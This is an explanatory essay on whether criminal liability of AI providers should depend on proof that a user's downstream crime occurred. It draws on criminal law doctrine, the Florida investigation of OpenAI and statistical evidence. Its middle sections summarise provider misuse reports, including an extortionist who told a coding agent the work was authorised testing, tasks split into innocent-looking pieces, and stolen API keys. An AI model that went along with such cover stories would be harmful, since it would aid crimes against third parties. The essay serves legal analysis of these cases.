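# Should AI provider liability require proof that a downstream crime actually occurred?

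## What must be proved, and about whom

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model, releases it or runs it as a service. Provider liability for downstream crime is the company's legal responsibility for crimes that users commit with the model's help. Criminal law has old rules about people who help others commit crimes, but most of them suit a helper who knows one offender and one plan. An AI provider may have millions of users and know almost nothing about any of them.

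A prosecutor might obtain a provider's chat logs and find that the model helped people who seemed to be planning crimes. The accounts carry false names or none, nobody can say what the users did next, and a few may have been writing fiction. The prosecutor can therefore prove that the model helped, but not that any crime followed. Whether a charge against the provider can survive without that proof depends on how the legislature wrote the offence. It can require that the crime happened, or it can punish the help itself or the danger that the help created.

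Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does not have this problem, because there is a crime, a suspect and a chat log. The state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened it in April 2026 over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Investigators say that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and that it answered. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier's office said that under state law anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may count as a principal if that crime "is committed or attempted". That condition makes no difference to the Florida State case, but it would probably defeat the prosecutor with the anonymous logs.

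Prosecutors also worry about the stage before any crime occurs. On 3 December 2026 the coalition Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). It urged them to expand their safeguards (measures against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring, account bans and limits on release) to stop people from using their services to plan gun violence.

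### Conduct, result and fault

A prosecutor has to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The conduct element is what the defendant did or failed to do. The result element is a consequence of that conduct, such as a death or a loss of money. The fault element is the state of mind or carelessness that the offence requires. Manslaughter requires a death, but not every offence has a result element. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely.

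Releasing a model is an act, but leaving a suspicious account open looks more like an omission, which is harder to punish. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state legislatures, merely failing to act is an offence only if the law defining the offence covers it or another law imposes a duty to act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has raised a similar point in a civil suit over the Florida State shooting. The company argues that it had no duty to warn, which concerns conduct, and that it could not have known what the gunman planned, which concerns fault.

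Where an offence has a result element, the prosecutor must also prove causation. The Code's test, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, first requires that the result would not have occurred but for the conduct. That is hard to show when the user could have found the same information in a library. The relevant measure is then uplift, which is how much more able or likely a user is to commit a crime with the model than without it.

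The Code has four levels of fault. A provider acts with purpose if the crime is its conscious object, as when it builds a model to sell to fraudsters. It acts with knowledge if it is aware that the result is practically certain. For an existing fact, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the defendant actually believes the fact does not exist. A provider is reckless if it consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. Managers who read that the safeguards do not work and release the model anyway, for no good reason, might be reckless. A provider is negligent if it should have noticed such a risk but did not, and that failure grossly departs from reasonable care. A provider that ran no tests might be negligent.

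Because the risk must be unjustifiable, a jury may excuse even a substantial risk from a model that makes crime easier for a few people but does useful work for everyone else. If a statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness by default. The four levels are binding law in some states, including New Hampshire, whose version is in the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*.

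The second level is harder to apply to a provider with many users. A shopkeeper who sells one kitchen knife cannot be practically certain that it will be used in a stabbing, but a provider with millions of users can be practically certain that somebody will misuse its model, even while correctly believing that any given user probably won't. It is far from obvious that such certainty amounts to knowing about a crime.

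### How a company commits a crime

Companies are convicted of crimes. *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, lists Volkswagen over its emissions cheating and Exxon over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and notes that Purdue Pharma had just incurred more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties for its part in the opioid crisis. But a company has no mind of its own, so the law needs a rule for treating an individual's crime as the company's.

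The broad American federal rule comes from *New York Central* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of a railway for illegal rebates to favoured shippers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability and generative AI, explains that a company is criminally liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be quite junior.

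British law used to be much narrower. For decades the main test was whether the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", which in a large firm might be nobody below the board. Parliament first relaxed that test for economic crimes. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then extended the relaxed test to every offence from 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within actual or apparent authority. Senior managers are defined by function, not title, and include people with a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the business is run, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. An executive who approves a model's release would very likely qualify. The engineer who ran the safety tests probably would not, though in an American federal court that engineer's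 crime could be enough to make the company liable.

Both rules start from a human offender, and the model is not one. In *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for a Council of Europe committee, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) reject punishing AI systems because they cannot judge their own actions morally or grasp what punishment is for. Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person is therefore little help to a prosecutor. The prosecutor has to identify something that someone at the company did, such as training the model in a certain way, approving its release or ignoring a warning. The Florida subpoena is consistent with that search, since it demands organisational charts, lists of employees, and internal policies on users' threats and on reporting crime to the police. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, told AFP that a convincing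 case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and did not take it seriously enough.

### Four legal structures

Under accessory liability, a helper shares the guilt for a crime (the principal offence) that another person, the principal, commits. The helper is not guilty as an accessory unless the principal commits that offence or, in some systems, at least attempts it.

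Inchoate liability is liability for a step towards a crime, such as an attempt, a conspiracy or an act of assistance. A defendant who takes that step with the required fault is guilty whether or not the crime follows.

A standalone facilitation offence makes it a crime to give specified help or supply a specified tool. The prosecutor has to prove that act and the fault element, but not that anyone used the help or tool to commit a crime.

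An endangerment offence is a crime of creating a danger. For a concrete endangerment offence, the prosecutor must prove that there was a real danger in the particular case. An abstract endangerment offence requires proof only of the conduct and any required fault, because the legislature has banned that conduct as generally dangerous.

A prosecutor can also charge the company directly with causing harm, without proving the user's guilt. The lawyers AFP consulted considered recklessness and negligence the most plausible charges against OpenAI. A reckless homicide charge still requires a death, so it would not help when nobody knows whether anyone was hurt.

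### Three meanings of "proof of a downstream crime"

A legislature that insists on a downstream crime still has to decide what counts as proving one.

The law could require that a court has already convicted a user. This is easy to check, since the prosecutor only has to produce the judgment. But it makes the provider's liability depend on whether the police catch the user. If the user escapes abroad or dies during the attack, there will never be a conviction.

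The law could let the prosecutor prove a particular crime in the provider's own trial. The court would have to be satisfied that someone committed that crime against a particular victim with the model's help, but it would not need to know the offender's name. The provider could contest any part of this account, including whether the event was a crime.

The law could also accept statistical proof that some user must have committed a crime, without evidence of which user or which crime. The provider could then dispute the arithmetic, but it could not argue that the victim was mistaken or that the offender got the idea elsewhere, because the prosecutor would not have identified a victim or an offender.

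A draft law can easily leave unclear whether the user must be convicted before the company is liable, or whether prosecutors can prove the user's crime for the first time in the case against the company. In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies that own, distribute or control an AI system that "participates in a crime", as CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* put it. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and suspension of business in the state. The quoted phrase could fit either reading. The full text might have settled the question, but Uthmeier's office had not released it, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Barring a special session, Florida's legislature will not take up the idea before March 2027.

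### Fault is a separate choice

Ford's trial in Indiana suggests that even after prosecutors prove a crime, they may struggle to prove the company's own culpability. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the design flaw and accepted it to save money. Nobody disputed the deaths, but the jury acquitted Ford because it did not find that what the company knew and failed to do amounted to criminal recklessness.

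*Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, a Daily Journal article by a criminal law teacher, predicts the same obstacle to prosecuting AI developers as accomplices. It argues that if a model serves lawful purposes and its developers have no stake in anyone's crime, prosecutors cannot prove an accomplice's state of mind, no matter how foreseeable the occasional tragedy is. That holds even if the user has been convicted and the log is complete.

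A provider can be reckless even if, by luck, nobody gets hurt. A legislature must therefore decide separately whether a crime must have occurred and what the provider must have known or intended. It can combine the answers in any way. American law on aiding and abetting generally requires both a crime and a purpose that it succeed. Reckless homicide requires a death but no purpose to cause it. An attempt requires purpose but no completed crime, and an endangerment offence can require only recklessness, also without a completed crime. Much of the argument about AI companies treats the two decisions as one, but an objection to one is not necessarily an objection to the other.

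### Five test cases

The following cases all concern one hypothetical provider. It runs a general-purpose model that it did not design for crime and that millions of people use, almost all of them lawfully. It also keeps logs. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, distinguishes "malicious" interactions with AI, which somebody sets up or uses to cause harm, from "dangerous" ones, which are lawful but can cause unintended harm. From this provider's side, the interactions are "dangerous".

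In case A, a court has convicted a user of a serious crime. The logs show that the model gave the user practical help with it.

In case B, investigators can prove that a crime took place and that the model contributed to it, because details of the crime match the logs of one account. The police never identify the account holder, who used a false name.

In case C, the model has helped so many users who seemed to be planning crimes that, statistically, at least one of them almost certainly went ahead, but no one can identify a particular crime.

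In case D, the model helps a user prepare a crime, and the police arrest the user before the user acts. Liability can depend heavily on how far the preparations had gone, since under a rule like Florida's an attempt is enough to make a helper liable. It can also depend on the kind of help. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a common-law rule under which someone who encourages the offender is liable even if the crime never happens, but someone who merely assists is not.

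In case E, the provider tests its safeguards before releasing a new model, and testers obtain help that the model should refuse. The managers responsible read the results and release the model anyway. Nobody knows of any misuse.

| Case | Has a court convicted a user? | Can the prosecutor prove a particular downstream crime? | Can the prosecutor show that some user must have offended? |
|---|---|---|---|
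| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes, almost certainly |
| D | No | No, only preparation | No |
| E | No | No | No |

Cases A to D specify the evidence about users but not what the provider knew, so each can be combined with any of the four levels of fault. In Case E, there is unusually good evidence about the provider's state of mind but none about users.

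## Why a particular user's crime can rarely be proved

A prosecutor who starts from a provider's records usually has to establish five things: that the model gave harmful help, who received it, what that person intended, that the person went on to commit a crime, and that the help contributed to it. In case A, the police and an earlier court have already established most of these. In other cases, each doubtful point lowers the chance that all five are true. If a prosecutor were 80% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, that chance would be only about 33%.

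The available evidence depends heavily on where the model runs. A provider that hosts a model on computers it owns or rents can log every exchange. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model in private.

### The exchange and the account

Even the logs of a hosted model can be incomplete. Some services store no customer data, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models, describes a platform for life scientists whose operators used such a service to hide their users' requests. Other users split a project into innocent-looking pieces. Engineers developing guided rockets in northern Yemen spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed their purpose. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating personas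 on Claude in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play because the deception was in the surrounding business.

Even a complete log shows only which account was used, not who used it. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys (the credentials that give software access to a model), so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

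Providers do trace some users, as when Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. But it attributes other operations with only "medium confidence", which may be enough to ban an account but is not enough to convict anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) places a network of scammers in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet without naming anyone. Some of the scammers may have been trafficking victims whom the gang forced to work, and they might have a defence of duress.

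### What the user intended

Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research and declined to assert that any of the scientists meant harm. For example, one application proposed to identify genes that help an orthopoxvirus escape the immune system, and a scientist could want that knowledge either to weaken a virus or to strengthen one. The user may not even know what the research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

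Capable offenders also prepare a cover story. The extortionist in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that the job was authorised security testing. Open talk of crime often comes from amateurs, and some comes from novelists and people showing off. A prosecutor who searches the logs for stated intentions will therefore tend to find careless offenders and people who were never going to offend.

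### What happened after the ban

Providers often discover misuse while the user is still preparing. They then ban the account, which cuts off their best source of information about what the user does next.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a note on the impact of each case. In a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, the main evidence was what the scammers had typed. It suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. In a second scam, fake lawyers offered to recover lost money. A public warning from the FBI provided outside evidence of the scheme, but OpenAI still could not confirm any victim's loss. In a third case, users in China drafted flattering emails to American officials and policy analysts, but OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent them.

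OpenAI's other reports have the same gap. The company does not know the total losses from the Poipet network, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the activity of several banned networks as "what appear to be attempts to defraud people online".

Influence campaigns are easier to trace because their aim is to publish. OpenAI's investigators matched text from ChatGPT accounts to articles and comments online. In October, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign even had a public front, a fake research centre in Latin America. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then relies on public sources and other companies. But covert propaganda is not always a crime, so the acts that a provider can trace most easily may be of little use to a prosecutor.

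Hacking is different because a model can now carry out the crime itself. The 2025 extortionist used Claude Code to scan networks, collect passwords, sort the stolen files and write ransom notes, in a campaign that may have affected 17 or more organisations. The provider's records of such a campaign include the break-ins but may not include the payment, which the victim would make in Bitcoin. In 2026 an affiliate of the data-theft group ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work. A prosecutor with records like these could be in case B, with a particular crime and an unknown offender. As more hacking runs through agents, a provider's hacking cases should look more like B and less like C.

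Sometimes a provider learns the outcome because the user comes back. The Yemeni engineers test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

The reports don't show what percentage of the time a provider knows what happened, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and says that they are not typical misuse. The reports do suggest that a provider may see the crime if its model carries it out, and otherwise has to rely on public traces, tips or the user's own word.

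### Whether the help mattered

Even if a prosecutor identifies both the user and the crime, the user might have committed it without the model's help. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. According to OpenAI, the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway. If the model had agreed, the log would have shown a plan followed by a matching campaign, and a prosecutor could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the campaign depended on the model.

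Offenders also combine tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that banned users were adding AI to their existing methods and increasingly using several models. In the dating-app operation, Claude held the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model made the pictures. Each provider could say that only the others' help mattered. Accessory law doesn't always require proof that the help made a difference, but when a prosecutor does have to prove it, one provider's logs will contain little evidence of what the user could have done without that provider's model.

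### Downloadable weights

A developer that publishes weights has no logs to search. Any remaining evidence is on the user's computer, and the police will not seize that computer unless they already suspect its owner. If they do seize it, they may have a case like A or D. A case like C is much harder to construct because nobody can count the users the model helped. The developer may know the number of downloads, but that number includes downloads by businesses, students and researchers, and one download can serve thousands of people.

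Offenders can also move from a hosted model to local ones. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the design work but not the surveillance. Any rule that relies on logs will therefore burden a provider that keeps them more than a developer that never had any.

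### Measuring uplift

Even if nobody can trace individual crimes, researchers can study how much a model helps people in general. Anthropic's investigators judge this uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but nobody has observed the same offenders working without AI. A randomised trial provides a comparison by assigning some participants to work with AI and others to work without it.

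*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a dual-use biology laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests.

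Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759), but with only nine successes the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further in the intermediate steps. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

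Uplift appears much larger on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight sets of such tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. The models on their own often did better than the novices using them. Answering a question about a procedure is evidently not the same as carrying it out, though the laboratory result may already be out of date. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer say the same of its current ones.

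The trial evidence on hacking is thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice through hacking exercises and surveyed 29 practitioners, but it had no randomised comparison group, so it cannot measure how much AI helped. Real attacks provide more striking evidence. The hacker with the stolen keys, apparently working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, but nobody knows how many the same person would have broken into without AI.

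Trials also measure only what people are able to do, not what they are inclined to do. The participants were volunteers doing tasks that researchers had set, and no ethics board would approve a trial that gave models to would-be poisoners and counted the deaths. An average effect also doesn't establish what happened in one person's case. Hong and colleagues knew who all their participants were and recorded their chats for eight weeks, but they could not say whether any of the four people who succeeded with models had needed them, since five people succeeded without models.

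### Case C in numbers

Suppose the model in case C has helped 10,000 users, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of offending. The expected number of crimes is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the users act independently, the chance that nobody offends is 0.999^10,000, so the chance of at least one crime is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%.

That near-certainty depends on the assumed rate, which misuse reports can't supply.

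| Each user's chance of offending | Expected crimes among 10,000 users | Chance of at least one crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The chance of at least one crime also depends on whether users' outcomes are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's instructions contain a mistake that makes the crime impossible for everyone, and that otherwise each user has a 1 in 500 chance of offending. The expected number of crimes is still 10, but the chance of at least one is only about 50%.

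If these users would have committed 6 crimes without the model, the uplift is 4 crimes. This is a net figure, so the model might have led to 6 new crimes while deterring 2 other people from committing theirs. Even if the model only added crimes, each of the 10 has just a 40% chance of being an extra one, and nobody can identify any particular crime as one of the 4.

Counting crimes afterwards might not reveal the uplift either. Suppose the model raises the average number of crimes from 6 to 10. Chance alone would still produce 6 or fewer about 13% of the time with the model, and 10 or more about 8% of the time without it. The average of 10 is also a guess. If the range that Hong and colleagues found for laboratory tasks applied to crimes, which is a big assumption, an average of 6 crimes without the model would become anything from 4 to 16 with it.

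### Could statistics satisfy a criminal court?

A probability of 99.995% is better than most eyewitnesses can offer, but philosophers have long doubted that a probability alone is enough for a verdict. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid, and no tickets or witnesses to show which ones. The organisers sue one spectator, who has a 50.1% chance of being a gatecrasher. Most people think the organisers shouldn't win, even though a civil claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. On the same evidence, they could also win against everyone else in the stands, including the 499 who paid. Even if 999 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, it would still seem wrong to convict a spectator merely for being there.

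Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986) that the figure lacks the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness normally reports seeing someone climb the fence because that person climbed it. The proportion of gatecrashers in the crowd has no such connection to what this spectator did, so a correct verdict would be a matter of luck. One can object that courts should care about accuracy rather than causes. A court that trusts a witness who is right 80% of the time, but rejects a statistic that is right 99.9% of the time, will convict more innocent people.

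David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher take up that objection in "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012). They call evidence sensitive if a court relying on it would probably have reached a different belief if the facts had been different. If the spectator had paid, a witness would probably not have reported a climb, but the crowd figures would have been the same. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher prefer sensitive evidence for a practical reason, since they do not think courts should give up accuracy just to satisfy a theory of knowledge. If courts punished people on crowd figures, a spectator would gain little by paying, because paying would hardly change the risk of punishment.

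Either account would protect an individual user in case C, who in any event has only a 0.1% chance of being an offender. But the defendant is the provider, so the prosecutor can reply that the claim is only that somebody among the 10,000 users offended, and that proving this puts no innocent user at risk of punishment. The provider's own logs record what it did, so proving that requires no statistics. In the rodeo case too, nobody doubts that somebody climbed the fence, because there were 1,000 people in the stands and only 499 payments.

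This reply is sound but incomplete, because the rodeo figures are counts and the 99.995% is a forecast. The rodeo's organisers counted people and money, and they would have counted more money if everyone had paid. The forecast would be the same even if, against the odds, none of the 10,000 users had committed a crime. To replace it with a count, the prosecutor would have to find out what a sample of the provider's users actually did. A sample with a crime rate above zero would contain at least one real crime, which the prosecutor could try to prove instead, as in case B. In a true case C, the rate will therefore nearly always come from other people, such as another provider's users or the offenders whom the police happened to catch, and the defence can argue that those people were different. A rise in recorded crime after the model's release would be a count, but a rise from 6 to 10 could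 be chance.

A court would also lack facts it ordinarily needs, such as which crime was committed and where. Ten threats and ten murders call for very different sentences, and a crime committed abroad may be outside the court's jurisdiction. Where an offence requires a particular downstream crime, the statistical evidence will therefore probably be insufficient, however high the rate. A legislature could write an offence that requires only proof that some user must have offended. However, a prosecutor with reliable evidence of such a rate could already show that the help was dangerous, and an endangerment offence would require no further proof of its effects.

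## Accessory liability: guilt that depends on another person's crime

Of the four structures, accessory liability has the closest tie to a downstream crime, and Florida's Attorney General cited it when he opened his investigation of OpenAI. American federal law, English law and German law differ in detail, but under all three a prosecutor must prove that a principal committed an offence, that the defendant helped or encouraged it, and that the defendant had the required state of mind.

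### The rule in three legal systems

Under the American federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is punishable as a principal. The statute does not create a separate crime of aiding, so someone who lends a car for a bank robbery is guilty of bank robbery and faces the same maximum sentence as the robbers. If the robbers back out the night before, the lender is not guilty of robbery, because none took place. An attempted robbery can be enough, but only because Congress has specifically made attempted bank robbery a crime, since federal law has no general attempt statute.

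In England, the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 also treats a helper as a principal offender. The Act does not define the fault element, so judges have had to define it. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court restated their rule that the helper must intentionally assist or encourage the offence. A person who helps with an attempt can be guilty of aiding the attempt.

Section 27 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person to commit an intentional unlawful act. The principal does not have to be blameworthy. An adult who helps a 12-year-old to steal can be guilty of aiding theft, although the child is too young for criminal responsibility. But the principal must have acted intentionally. If a user follows a model's chemistry instructions and carelessly causes an explosion that kills a neighbour, nobody can be guilty of aiding the killing, because it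 was not intentional. German courts must also apply a lower sentencing range to the helper than to the principal, which American and English courts need not do.

### Why the helper's guilt derives from the principal's

Sanford Kadish, an American criminal law scholar, gave the best-known explanation of this dependence in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985). He argued that criminal law has two ways of blaming someone for a harm. The first is causation. A person who sets fire to a curtain is responsible for the house burning down, because fire spreads by physical laws. But the law treats a sane adult's choice as free, which means that earlier events do not cause it in the way a flame ignites a curtain. So if one person supplies petrol and another decides to burn down a house with it, the supplier has not caused the fire in the ordinary legal sense.

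The supplier would therefore not be liable on the basis of causation alone. Complicity, the second way of blaming someone, holds the supplier responsible for the arsonist's offence because the supplier chose to contribute to it. The supplier's guilt derives from the arsonist's, so if the petrol stays in the garage, there is no offence for the supplier to be complicit in.

The same reasoning explains an exception. If a murderer tricks a nurse into injecting poison, the law treats the murderer as having caused the death directly, because the nurse did not freely choose to kill. A model that breaks into computer networks on a user's instructions is at least as much the user's instrument as the nurse is the murderer's. So the user is the principal, and the provider can only be an accessory to the user's crime, not to the model's.

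Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, rejects Kadish's premise. In "Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability" (2007), he argues that one person can cause harm through another's free choice. On his view, most helpers cause the harm, usually to a lesser degree than the principal, and the law could judge them on that contribution without a separate doctrine of complicity. A provider's liability would still depend on a crime under Moore's theory, because the provider has caused no harm if no user did any.

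### What the prosecutor does not have to prove

The dependence used to be much stricter. Under the old common law, a court could not convict an accessory to a felony until it had convicted the principal, so the accessory went free if the principal fled, died or was acquitted. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained in *Standefer v. United States* (1980) that every party to a felony had faced the death penalty, so judges developed procedural rules that tended to protect accessories. Parliament abandoned the rule in 1848, Congress followed in 1909, and by 1980 only four American states clearly kept it.

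Standefer ran Gulf Oil's tax department and authorised five holidays for the federal tax agent who was auditing the company. A jury acquitted the agent of accepting three of the trips as unlawful payment. A second jury then convicted Standefer of aiding the agent in accepting all five. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions, although the verdicts on those three trips conflict.

Burger had practical reasons for accepting the conflict. Juries sometimes acquit out of compassion, and the government can't appeal. A court may also exclude evidence against one defendant that it can admit against another. Suppose the police search a user's phone illegally, the court excludes the chats, and the user goes free as a result. The prosecutor might still be able to use the provider's own copy against the provider. *Standefer* kept the requirement of an underlying crime, so the prosecutors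 had to prove in Standefer's own trial, beyond reasonable doubt, that the agent had broken the law.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *What Is Not Required To Prove Aiding And Abetting*, a page from an archived manual last updated in 1998, there must be a guilty principal, but the government does not have to prove who it was if the evidence shows that someone committed the crime. The helper does not have to know who it was either. Some courts have also convicted helpers when the principal escaped conviction through a personal defence such as insanity.

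A user's conviction may be of limited use to an American prosecutor in the provider's trial. In *Kirby v. United States* (1899), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the convictions of three thieves to prove, against a man accused of receiving the goods, that the goods were stolen. The accused man had a constitutional right to confront the witnesses. The prosecutor would therefore probably have to prove the user's crime again, with live evidence, in the provider's trial. By contrast, English prosecutors can rely on another person's conviction under section 74 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, unless the defendant shows that it was wrong.

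### Help that made no difference

A helper can be guilty even if the principal would have succeeded alone. The classic authority is *State v. Tally* (1894), in which the Supreme Court of Alabama tried Judge Tally, a state judge, for misconduct in office. His brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, had ridden out to kill Ross, who had seduced their sister. A relative of Ross sent a telegram to warn him. Tally sent his own telegram to the operator at the receiving end, whom he knew: "Do not let the party warned get away." The operator did not deliver the warning in time, and the Skeltons, who did not know Tally had helped them, shot Ross dead.

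Nobody could show that the warning would have saved Ross, but the court held it was enough that Tally's help made the killing easier, or deprived Ross of "a single chance of life", even if he would very probably have died anyway. The court removed Tally from office.

Kadish thought this lenient test followed from his theory. Physics can settle whether a bridge would have stood without a certain bolt, but no law of nature settles whether the Skeltons would have given up without help, because that depended on their free choices. If complicity required proof that the principal would have acted differently without the help, prosecutors could hardly ever supply it. Joshua Dressler, another criminal law scholar, replied in a 1985 article that it is unjust to punish a trivial helper as severely as the killer, and proposed a lighter punishment for helpers whose contribution was not necessary to the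 crime.

Under *Tally*, the prosecutor can largely avoid having to measure uplift. If a user asked a model which train to take to the victim's town, and took it, the provider can't escape liability simply by showing that the timetable was also posted at the station. But the help must have actually aided the crime in some way. If the operator had ignored Tally's telegram, Tally would only have attempted to help. Likewise, an answer that the user never read, or read and discarded for a different plan, is not assistance under the traditional rule, though the Model Penal Code would count an attempt to aid if the principal went on to commit the crime.

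### What the helper must intend

The fault element is harder for prosecutors than any of this. Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana deal in Utah, and when the buyers ran off with the drugs, either Rosemond or a companion shot at them. Prosecutors were not sure who had fired, so they argued that Rosemond had either used a gun in a drug crime or aided the person who did. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an aider must intend to facilitate the whole crime, in this case an armed drug deal. To be guilty as an aider, Rosemond therefore had to know about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance to walk away.

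The court treated active participation with full knowledge as enough to show intention. But in a footnote, it left open the case of a gun dealer who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun. A provider resembles that dealer more than it resembles Rosemond, though it usually knows less about the customer.

English law had extended accessory liability further than American law, then narrowed it. Ameen Jogee stood outside a house shouting encouragement while his friend, inside, threatened a man with a kitchen knife and then stabbed him to death. Under a line of cases that began in 1984, a person who joined in one crime was guilty of a murder committed in the course of it if he had foreseen that his companion might kill with the intent required for murder. The Supreme Court held that this rule was mistaken. A jury may infer intention from foresight, but foresight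 alone is not enough. The court set aside Jogee's murder conviction, and a second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

Under *Jogee*, a helper can intend to assist a crime without caring whether the principal goes ahead, and the court suggested an arms supplier as a possible example. An English prosecutor might argue that an AI provider is in the same position. The provider knows that some people misuse its model, but a jury would need a reason to infer from this general foresight that somebody at the company intended to assist this user's crime. That inference is weak if the company trains its model to refuse such requests and bans people who make them.

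Timing weakens the case for holding a provider liable as an accessory. In an ordinary case, the person who helps also knows about the plan. When a model answers a user, usually no human at the company has read the request. The human acts behind the answer, such as training the model and approving its release, happened before the user typed anything. An employee who reads the log the next morning learns about the plan too late to prevent that answer, but could still prevent the next one. A provider that discovered a particular user's plan and knowingly kept serving that user would face a far greater risk of accessory liability than one that knew only its overall rate of misuse.

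An attack in British Columbia that killed eight people in February 2026 came closer to that situation. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged the alleged attacker's account and that staff considered telling the police, but the company decided not to. It banned the account months before the attack, but the user opened another. The ban is evidence that the company did not intend to assist. Not calling the police is an omission, which would not normally make the company an accessory unless the law required it to call.

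The Daily Journal predicts that prosecutions will fail at this point, partly because the developers have no stake in the crime. The lack of a stake is relevant evidence but not a defence in itself, since the U.S. Department of Justice notes that an aider need not be paid or have any interest in the outcome. Prosecutors could also argue that a provider with paying subscribers has a small stake. The provider's better argument is that it earns the same fee from a user who plans no crime.

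### A lower fault requirement in Germany

German law is less protective of helpers, because conditional intent is enough for aiding. A person has conditional intent if they recognise that a crime is a real possibility and accept it. Someone who recognises this possibility but seriously trusts that the crime will not happen is only negligent, and so cannot be liable as an aider.

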